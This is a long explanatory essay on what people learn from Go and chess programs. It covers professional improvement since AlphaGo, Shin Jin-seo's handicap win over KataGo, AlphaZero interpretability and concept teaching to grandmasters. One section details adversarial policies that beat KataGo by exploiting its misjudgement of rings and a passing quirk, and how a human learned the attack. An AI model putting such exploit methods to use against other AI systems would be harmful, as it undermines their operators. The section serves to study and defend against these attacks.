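New moves used to be worse than other moves and are now nearly as good. This gives limited support to the paper's title. Each game has only one "first new move" among the 60, so its extra gain of about half a point adds less than 0.01 to the average. Almost all of the measured improvement came from the other moves. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by getting players to reconsider their habits, but the regression doesn't show that.

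A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is worth roughly one point on the board. Each player makes thirty of the first 60 moves, so the gain adds up to 18 percentage points over that stretch. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, taking one point of compensation away from White at the start of a game lowers White's win probability by a similar amount, from 60% to 44%. One point is modest, but professionals do lose games by half a point.

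*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect. It reported that the average loss per move fell by 0.76 percentage points from 2.47, that players made fewer serious errors, and that young players benefited more. The study covers 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, exactly thirty per game, so it too leaves out most of each game.

### Memory or understanding

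Shin, Kim and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the program's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the improvement remained when the team removed them. It also appeared in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a new position by move 21. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the older records hardly changed the rise in novelty.

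According to tuesdaybornwhale, these tests suit chess but not Go. Early in a Go game, players mostly work on separate corners and sides, and they memorise patterns for each. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the whole board had been new since move 7, measured against a database of 80,000 games, yet by move 36 both players had played only moves they knew by heart. Departing from KataGo's first choice doesn't take players out of their preparation either, because there are often more than ten moves of nearly equal value and professionals know many of them. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60. The later moves matter more, and the earlier study had found no gain in those.

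On the tests, tuesdaybornwhale has the stronger argument, because a new arrangement of familiar corners would pass all of them. Novelty also rose in the same years that professionals settled on fewer corner patterns. Players who combined a few memorised patterns in new orders would produce both results.

But choosing among memorised patterns can take skill. KataGo rated each move in the context of the whole board, so a pattern in the wrong place would have scored lower. How much this proves depends on how strongly the corners affect one another at that stage. Morse thinks the programs' great strength in the opening lies in using one corner to influence another, whereas tuesdaybornwhale thinks the corners have little influence on one another so early.

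It is also too soon to conclude that professionals learned nothing about the middle game. The data on later moves end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero appeared, and they measure mistakes by the drop in win probability, which is larger for the same mistake when the game is close. If better openings made games closer at move 50, a professional could lose fewer points on the board than before and still show the same average loss in win probability.

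Middle-game positions may have become harder as well. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They placed an extra stone at random, used KataGo to see which groups and contested areas changed hands, and repeated this many times. A position scores high if the same stone tends to affect several areas at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this score was stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and stayed above its old level. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, so neural networks can't be the whole cause. Making the same number of mistakes in more interdependent positions would be an improvement, but showing this would require comparing positions of equal difficulty from before and after 2016. Errors still increase steadily through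 the late middle game as fights accumulate.

The measurements therefore suggest that professionals improved slightly in the opening, probably largely through memorization, but don't establish whether they improved at all in the middle game.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The series in July 2026 marked the tenth anniversary of Lee's match, but this time the human player had a handicap. Shin Jin-seo, aged 26, played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, while KataGo, as White, received only half a point instead of the usual compensation. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He chose two stones because three would have favoured him and, as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He planned to avoid fighting and protect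 his lead.

In the first game, the plan failed at KataGo's second move, which approached a corner stone from an unusual distance, three spaces away. Shin Jin-seo thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. According to Morse's account of Shin's interview afterwards, Shin played too defensively at first and then too aggressively to make up for it. At move 103 he tried to split White's stones in the centre from those on the lower side, and the win probability turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right. He resigned after 245 moves, nearly 29 points behind.

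The loss illustrates the weakness of memorised responses, which work only if the opponent plays the expected moves. But memorisation isn't solely to blame, since he was still ahead a hundred moves later.

Preparation worked much better in the second game. A corner fight developed into the "flying knife", a notoriously complicated joseki from the AlphaGo era in which one slip can ruin a position. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo chose it. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that KataGo invaded the corner and Shin steered the game into the long version. Either way, the players finished 53 moves in under six minutes and settled a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. According to Morse, Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo itself. KataGo had no information that its opponent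 might know them.

He could not rely on memory for the next moves. In the centre he could connect his stones and wait, or cut a large white group in two, which was riskier by KataGo's estimates. He checked his clock, saw that he had time to calculate, and cut at move 102. His estimated chance of winning dipped to 89% during the fight, but he came out ahead and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

KataGo opened the third game differently. Shin Jin-seo could have aimed for the same joseki but told reporters he did not want to win the same way twice. He took territory and avoided complications, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. The Korea Times reported that he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, which means he gave up only about seven points of his starting advantage. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of them deliberately to keep the position simple.

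### Whether ten years of training made the difference

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, credited the result to a decade of training with programs. Without that training, he said, "even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult". No one can test this claim directly, but some comparisons are relevant to it.

Chosun Ilbo cites an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone handicap to hold its own against today's KataGo. If that is right, Shin Jin-seo, who beat KataGo with two stones, is stronger than the program that beat Lee. However, the estimate did not come from games played under the conditions of Shin's match, which favoured him. KataGo could not calculate during his turns, and the organisers had not switched on its handicap mode, in which it plays the more aggressive moves that work against weaker opponents.

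Another comparison suggests that training with programs is not enough. Professionals often play casual games against FineArt, another strong program, with the same two-stone handicap. Morse estimates that they lose about 90% of these games, though they too have studied with programs for years. Those games allow only a minute per move, but Shin Jin-seo is also more talented than most of his colleagues and had spent months studying KataGo in particular. He said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to tell whether he could.

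The series shows that a person can learn long and difficult sequences from a program that gives no reasons, use them under pressure and keep control of the game after they end. It doesn't show that Shin Jin-seo judges positions as KataGo does. Morse believes that Shin Jin-seo calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo judged positions better. A professional may read out two lines of play, see that one should win by about seven points and the other by about nine, and be unable to tell which is which. This was also the difficulty with move 37, and ten years of access to the programs' ratings have not removed it. Shin Jin-seo won by reducing the need for such judgements. He first played a joseki that filled a quarter of the board, and then kept the positions simple, which the handicap allowed him to do.

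The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year against the top-ranked player and gradually strengthen KataGo's settings, starting with its handicap mode and calculation during the opponent's turns. If Shin Jin-seo keeps winning with two stones, it will be less likely that the favourable conditions of 2026 explain his success that year.

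## A flaw in KataGo that expert play had not revealed

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in July 2026. More than three years earlier, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot that started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine won because he had studied the games of a program that a research team had built to find ways of beating KataGo, not because he was a stronger player than Shin.

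### A program trained only to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) calls this program an adversary. The adversary learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's network but did not use its weights. They first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

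The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a quirk of scoring. A game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, even if they could not avoid capture. KataGo passed while predicting a win by about 134 points, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost by about 86. The team added a rule against passing early, and this adversary lost every game after that.

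They then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It found a different weakness, which also worked on KataGo without the patch. The table shows its results against the unpatched version, with KataGo's search measured in visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
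| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best professionals at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

It was still a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

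### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties, so players constantly count liberties during a fight.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a square of four white stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead (unable to escape capture), and KataGo surrounded them. From move 74 the adversary gradually surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. Over the next hundred moves, KataGo's stones joined into a ring around the dead white stones, with more white stones outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.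 It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which decided the game.

In such games KataGo typically put its chances above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the very last move before it.

More search helped KataGo but did not remove the flaw. The team's Go expert picked ten positions that were KataGo's last chance to save a game. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion. This is less surprising given that the search depends on the network's ratings, and the network rated nearly every position before the capture as won. The adversary also adapted to deeper search. When KataGo used 10 million visits, its decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six when it searched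 less.

### What went wrong inside the network

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, proposed an explanation in the comments on an online post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board received information only from its immediate neighbours. Information about a liberty at the far end of a group therefore had to travel stone by stone through many layers. The easiest way to count liberties is to keep a running total along the group in one direction, adding each stone's liberties in turn.

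This works if the group has ends. But suppose 20 stones form a ring with 5 liberties. After 20 steps the total is 5, which is right, but nothing marks where the count began, so after 40 steps it is 10 and the ring looks much safer than it is. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a routine that follows connections without recording where it has been, which works on branching structures but fails on loops. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play would rarely have penalised the shortcut.

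Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. Some of his evidence came from editing positions. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and therefore whether a group will survive. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that the big error appeared when an edit closed a ring, but not when a group surrounded enemy stones without linking back to itself.

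Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other, while the right move and the winner stayed the same. In layer 26, two or three sets of activations differed across the whole board. The same sets changed when KataGo trained on ring positions, and they showed nothing unusual when the team edited a position whose ring was already broken. This is good evidence that these activations respond to rings, but the cause may lie in earlier layers. The results also do not reveal the counting rule Wu had proposed, about which he wrote, "Definitely it's not proven!"

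A simple miscount is also unlikely to fully explain the flaw, because a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network liberty counts. The error may instead affect how the network estimates a group's chances in the coming fight.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the flaw. They trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information within a single layer. With enough search, the program played at about the level of top professionals. An adversary that was adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits per move, again by capturing rings. The flaw can therefore occur without convolution, though the rarity of rings in self-play may still be a cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines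 convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

### From game records to a method people can use

Pelrine, the Go expert on both teams, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He places a small group where the program will surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring from outside and secures the capture before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

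Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on the KGS server. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine extra stones, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI after a computer program finds its weakness* quotes him calling the method "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people have since used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

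The adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly got these opponents' moves wrong. Pelrine, by contrast, had learned a plan that he could adjust when an opponent played differently.

This counts as a lesson because people who learned it did better in new games against new opponents. Pelrine found the common pattern in the adversary's games and described it in words that others could follow. The adversary produced no explanation of its moves. KataGo did not report the flaw, and its win probabilities would have led a student to believe that the ring was safe.

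Professionals had gained little from studying AlphaGo's games alone. The ring was probably easier to learn because it has a visible shape and the attack ends in a capture, whereas the value of AlphaGo's wall after move 37 emerged only gradually. Learning the attack also teaches less than an explanation of KataGo would, since a player can use it to win without knowing why the network misjudges rings.

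### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had chosen by hand, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. But the adversary won almost half its games after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network.

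Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the win rates of ring-making adversaries trained against each version:

| Version of KataGo | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
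| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

The rising figures do not mean KataGo got worse, because each version faced a different adversary, and Wang and colleagues stopped training theirs early to meet a conference deadline. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. One newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

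KataGo learned to handle rings like those it had trained on, but failed when the ring was longer or had a different group inside. People barely notice these differences, since they can save the ring in each case by capturing the stones inside it. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, argued that fights around rings vary enormously with the size of the ring, the liberties of every group involved and many other factors. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. KataGo apparently doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights to rings.

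Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needed no ring. KataGo let its opponent capture two stones in a shape where it would normally capture one back, but doing so would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though more search soon made it less effective. Wu found that the network's raw predictions did not change when he switched to a different version of the repetition rule. The shape is common but the rule almost never matters, so ordinary games would have contained few examples from which the network could learn to connect them.

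The newest KataGo network with published attack rates appears to be the one from May 2024. KataGo adopted transformers in 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Fewer errors in ordinary games would not show that the flaw has gone, and the earlier transformer had it too. However, the new networks are stronger, and only an adversary trained against them could show how vulnerable they are.

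### A missing concept or an ordinary weakness

KataGo may have lacked a concept every beginner has. To make this more precise, Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. They argue that KataGo fails even a weak version of this test, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. The test slightly favors people, since an all-knowing observer chooses when they take over, and being asked to take over tells them there is something to look for.

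But perhaps any player would lose to an opponent trained for long enough against a fixed copy of them. A commenter on the post where Wu gave his theory imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. TechSpot reports that the adversary trained for more than a million games against KataGo, and no human player has faced anything similar. The novice's wins don't rule this out, because nobody had trained the adversary to beat novices. The comparison also puts KataGo at a disadvantage because its weights stayed the same throughout, while a person who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game.

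The commenter's argument gives good reason to expect that KataGo had some weakness, and the passing trick and the two-stone gift fit it well. But it doesn't explain why a weakness would be so obvious to people, or why several independently trained programs would share it. A faulty concept explains both better. Still, "lacked" is too strong, because KataGo judges most groups better than people do. It seems to have learned a concept of safety that matches the human one almost everywhere but differs on large rings, where experts had little opportunity to notice the difference.

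### What an explanation would have had to contain

A faithful explanation of KataGo's moves could have left the flaw hidden. If someone had asked why it played elsewhere instead of saving the ring, the correct answer would have been that it rated the ring as safe, which repeats the mistake. To expose the flaw, an explanation would have had to include how the network judges safety. If Wu is right, the network adds up liberties along connected stones with nothing to stop it from counting the same ones again. A programmer who read that could have thought to try a loop on the board.

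Checking the explanation against ordinary games would not have been enough. Those games contain so few large rings that a probe trained to read liberty counts from the activations could have looked almost perfect. A more demanding standard has the same problem. *Challenge know everything that the best go bot knows about*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that someone who fully understands a Go program should be able to write a new one that plays just like it, without copying the weights. A new program that counted liberties correctly might match KataGo in nearly every ordinary game but lack the flaw.

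Wu recalled that people first noticed KataGo misjudging rings in 2020 or 2021, and that he had found the same error in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The error seemed to matter little while rings were so rare. A warning would have had to describe not only this error but also how KataGo responds to a bad player who gives up most of the board. KataGo surrounds stones that are already dead, and when it is far ahead it leaves its own ring undefended, so an opponent can produce the rare position in game after game.

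## Finding AlphaZero's chess ideas and teaching them to grandmasters

Lost games revealed KataGo's mistaken judgement of rings, but a good idea inside a program is harder to notice because its only visible effect is more wins. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's activations. They first checked which human chess concepts they could find there. Later they searched for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess.

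### Reading a concept with a probe

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of its network along the way. The network processes a chess position through 20 layers, and two separate branches then compute the policy and the value. Each of the 20 layers has 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board.

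To find out whether a layer contains a human concept, the team trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's activations. The w's and b belong to the probe and are trained to make its estimates as accurate as possible, with a penalty on large w's that sets most of them to zero. AlphaZero's own weights do not change. The formula is deliberately too simple to compute much, so if it gives good estimates in new positions, the network must already have done most of the computation.

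A probe can find a difference between two networks that an opponent could never find by playing them. The two versions of the toy network that decided whether to trade queens are an example. The concept here is the number of textbook reasons for a trade, which is 0, 1 or 2. In the original network, 1.25 × A equals this number in all four situations. In the second network, both neurons are at 0 when neither reason holds and also when both do, so no probe could tell these two situations apart.

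The team needed concepts that a computer could calculate in any position. They took some from the scores that Stockfish 8 adds up, such as those for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on new ones.

Many of the probes worked, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In a preprint of the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and it became more accurate from layer to layer. The network therefore seems to look ahead a little before any search.

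In 12 extreme errors, the probe for Stockfish's score favoured White far more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can rely on its search to resolve such an exchange, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network apparently has to take the capture into account.

### When the concepts appeared

The probes detected most concepts poorly before about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the total, and then their accuracy rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from human concepts alone. Material, the worth of each side's remaining pieces, mattered almost from the start. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the implied worth of each piece was close to the figures in beginners' books, where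 a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, compared games between the saved copies. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the copy from 16,000, and Kramnik thought this was because it had learned the value of material. He attributed the next improvement, up to 64,000 steps, mainly to king safety. One player's reading of a few hundred games could be wrong, but Kramnik reached his before seeing the results of the other analysis, and it gives the same order.

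The team also trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many players consider two of Black's third moves equally good, one with a knight and one with a pawn. Two of four training runs ended with a probability of about 90% for the knight move, and the other two with nearly as much for the pawn move. The correct explanation of why one of these programs plays the knight move rather than the pawn move might be little more than an accident of training.

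### What the probes could not read

Some concepts could barely be read from any layer, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns. AlphaZero may still use information about pawns, since that information may be spread over many squares and a probe with few non-zero weights cannot collect it all. A high score doesn't prove that the network represents a concept either, because the probe may have found something that usually accompanies it. The team ran the same probes on the bare position and on an untrained network to rule out concepts that are easy to read without any training, but these checks don't rule out that the probe found an accompanying feature instead of the concept.

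The larger gap was in the second half of the network. For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising at around layer 10, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on the list of concepts. The team split these layers' activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns.

### Concepts that a program only partly uses

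*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program has a concept and whether it uses it. The paper studied a version of AlphaZero for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on six-sided cells and the first to join their two edges of the board with a chain wins. Hex players learn early about the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can still connect the stones by taking the other.

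The team trained probes for nine such concepts. They also built positions that a player would win by using the concept and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the program could use the bridge and the other connecting patterns to win.

The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The probes detected these less accurately than the connecting patterns, and the program still played useless moves in about a quarter of the tests. Training may have given it little incentive to avoid them, because a win earns the same reward however long it takes, and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. Lovering and colleagues point out that people who try to learn concepts from machines will have to take this into account, because an idea that is useful to a person may be of little use to the program.

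The program also began to pass the tests of play before the probes improved. This suggests that its search found the patterns first and the network learned them later, when it trained to imitate the search. Anyone who looks only at the network may therefore miss ideas that still exist only in the search.

### Looking for ideas that people lack

A probe can find a concept only if someone has already defined it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Probes for human concepts cover the overlap, so Schut and colleagues searched the part that only machines know, and they give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. The understanding of rings that KataGo lacks belongs in the part that only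 people know.

A program may play better than people because it has ideas they lack, combines familiar ideas in a new way, or calculates more. The team counts new ideas and new combinations as superhuman knowledge and sets calculation aside. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, contains no irrelevant information and can be taught to another player or program. Most details of the method come from a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023).

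### From rejected lines to a concept vector

The search began with positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle late in its training. The team had the program play 1,308 games against itself from varied openings and kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier, slightly weaker version chose different moves.

In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of moves and replies and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues paired the chosen line with rejected ones and assumed that some concept explains the choice. They left out pairs in which the two lines had similar ratings and numbers of visits, because the choice between those lines might be arbitrary.

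They then looked for a concept vector, a list of numbers v with one entry for each activation in a layer. A position's score on the concept is v · z, which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding up the results. The vector solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every step t of the lines

The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The team tries to exclude irrelevant information by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which favours a sparse vector, with zeros almost everywhere. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

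Suppose a layer had only three activations and the lines were two moves long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (5, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Step 2 | (6, 2, 4) | (4, 3, 4) | (2, −1, 0) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line 5 and 6 points at the two steps and the rejected line 3 and 4. The vector (0, −2, −2) also puts the chosen line two points ahead at both steps, but its absolute values add up to 4 instead of 1, so the method selects the first vector. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written because the lines would tie at every step, so a working version needs a minimum margin, such as the two points in this example.

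In practice the lines ran for five or ten moves by either side, and the team added more rejected lines that branched off later from the chosen one. Even so, a vector with 16,384 entries in the layers that mattered had to meet at most a few dozen conditions. With so few conditions, the method can almost always find a vector that fits, whether or not it represents an idea.

The team therefore tested the method on concepts with known labels. They used puzzles sorted by strategic theme and found a vector for each theme from some of the puzzles. These vectors satisfied the conditions in about 92% of new cases. When the team shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction of a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This intervention tests the mechanism, as replacing Texas with California inside a language model did, and is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.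 But the test covered human themes, not the new concepts the grandmasters later studied.

### Which concepts survived

To test whether a vector was meaningful beyond the position it came from, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for other positions in which the vector ranked the chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

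They first gave the puzzles to a weaker version of the network, the student. For each concept, they chose the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the positions. This version could play chess but presumably did not know the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

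For the concepts the paper illustrates, students learned more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of puzzles brought them to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the students trained on puzzles also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the puzzles being instructive in general rather than from the particular concept.

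The next filter was for novelty. The team fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network and reduced each set of activations to a list of basic directions. They then measured how well each list could rebuild a concept vector:

novelty = error using the directions from human games − error using the directions from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this difference was positive for every number of directions they used. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates had survived the first stage, and this filter removed 27.1% of those, leaving 17 or 18.

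As evidence that there was something new to find, the paper reports that AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions in the last layer before the branches, compared with 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied in both sets, so they don't explain the difference. But the network had trained on its own games, so it may simply make finer distinctions among positions of that kind. The novelty score has a similar bias, since the vectors also came from AlphaZero's games.

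The score compares vectors with games, not with what grandmasters know, so a plan that they understand but rarely get to play could pass as new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop, but the solution was a quiet pawn move. After seeing it, the grandmaster called it "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the concepts produced an opening puzzle with White to play the ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings the bishop out to e3 and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has then made one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3 except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

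To show why this matters, Schut and colleagues follow one line of AlphaZero's search. After the bishop retreats, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and on move 12 White's queen captures the pawn that Black recaptured with. Black's remaining knight then moves, opening an attack on the queen by Black's bishop. White gives up the queen, taking the knight and then the bishop in return. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six, with no immediate checkmate to justify it, and White continues bringing out pieces. According to the paper, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

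The grandmaster liked the bishop move but explained it differently. According to the comment Schut and colleagues published, the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's pawn advances less attractive and gives White's pawns something to attack. The lines printed with the puzzle do not include the queen sacrifice. Both explanations are plausible reasons for choosing g5 over e3, but neither shows whether the concept vector represents provoking weaknesses, long-term sacrifices or something else.

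The other puzzles for this concept do not show exactly what it is. In one, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of the king, which players normally avoid. In another, a bishop move ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn. The team describes the common idea as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses, which is true of much good chess. They concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

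They also calculated which human concepts tend to occur with the new one, and the strongest links were to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their graph included 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

### Four grandmasters

The preprint thanks Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, without saying which results belong to whom. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set, and worked at home in three phases:

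1. They spent two hours on the first set of puzzles, noting their moves and their thoughts.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves and the main lines of its search.
3. They spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The grandmasters had about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each solution, though the one with four concepts had somewhat less. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's comments contained no wrong reasoning.

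| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

In the preprint, the last grandmaster scored 44% after the lesson, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles, but the 2025 paper reports 15 puzzles. Either way, the improvement from 38% to 44% is one puzzle.

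All four grandmasters improved, solving 11 more puzzles in total. If the two puzzle sets were equally hard and the answers independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But almost half the gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, which could easily be luck.

Schut and colleagues also looked at the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, about a seventh of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Eight rises and two falls, in whole puzzles with a net gain of 11, imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin.

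### Whether the concepts caused the improvement

The team assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, so neither was easier by design. But each set had four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could produce most of the gains in the table. The team acknowledges that difficulty varied. They could have checked how much this mattered by giving half the players the sets in the opposite order.

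A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas some of the student networks were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster would know that the answer was often a slow or odd-looking move, and could use this in the next set without having learned any particular concept. The paper argues that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are therefore probably less susceptible to such priming than weaker players. This is reasonable, but a player used to looking for surprising moves can still learn what kind of surprise to expect from AlphaZero.

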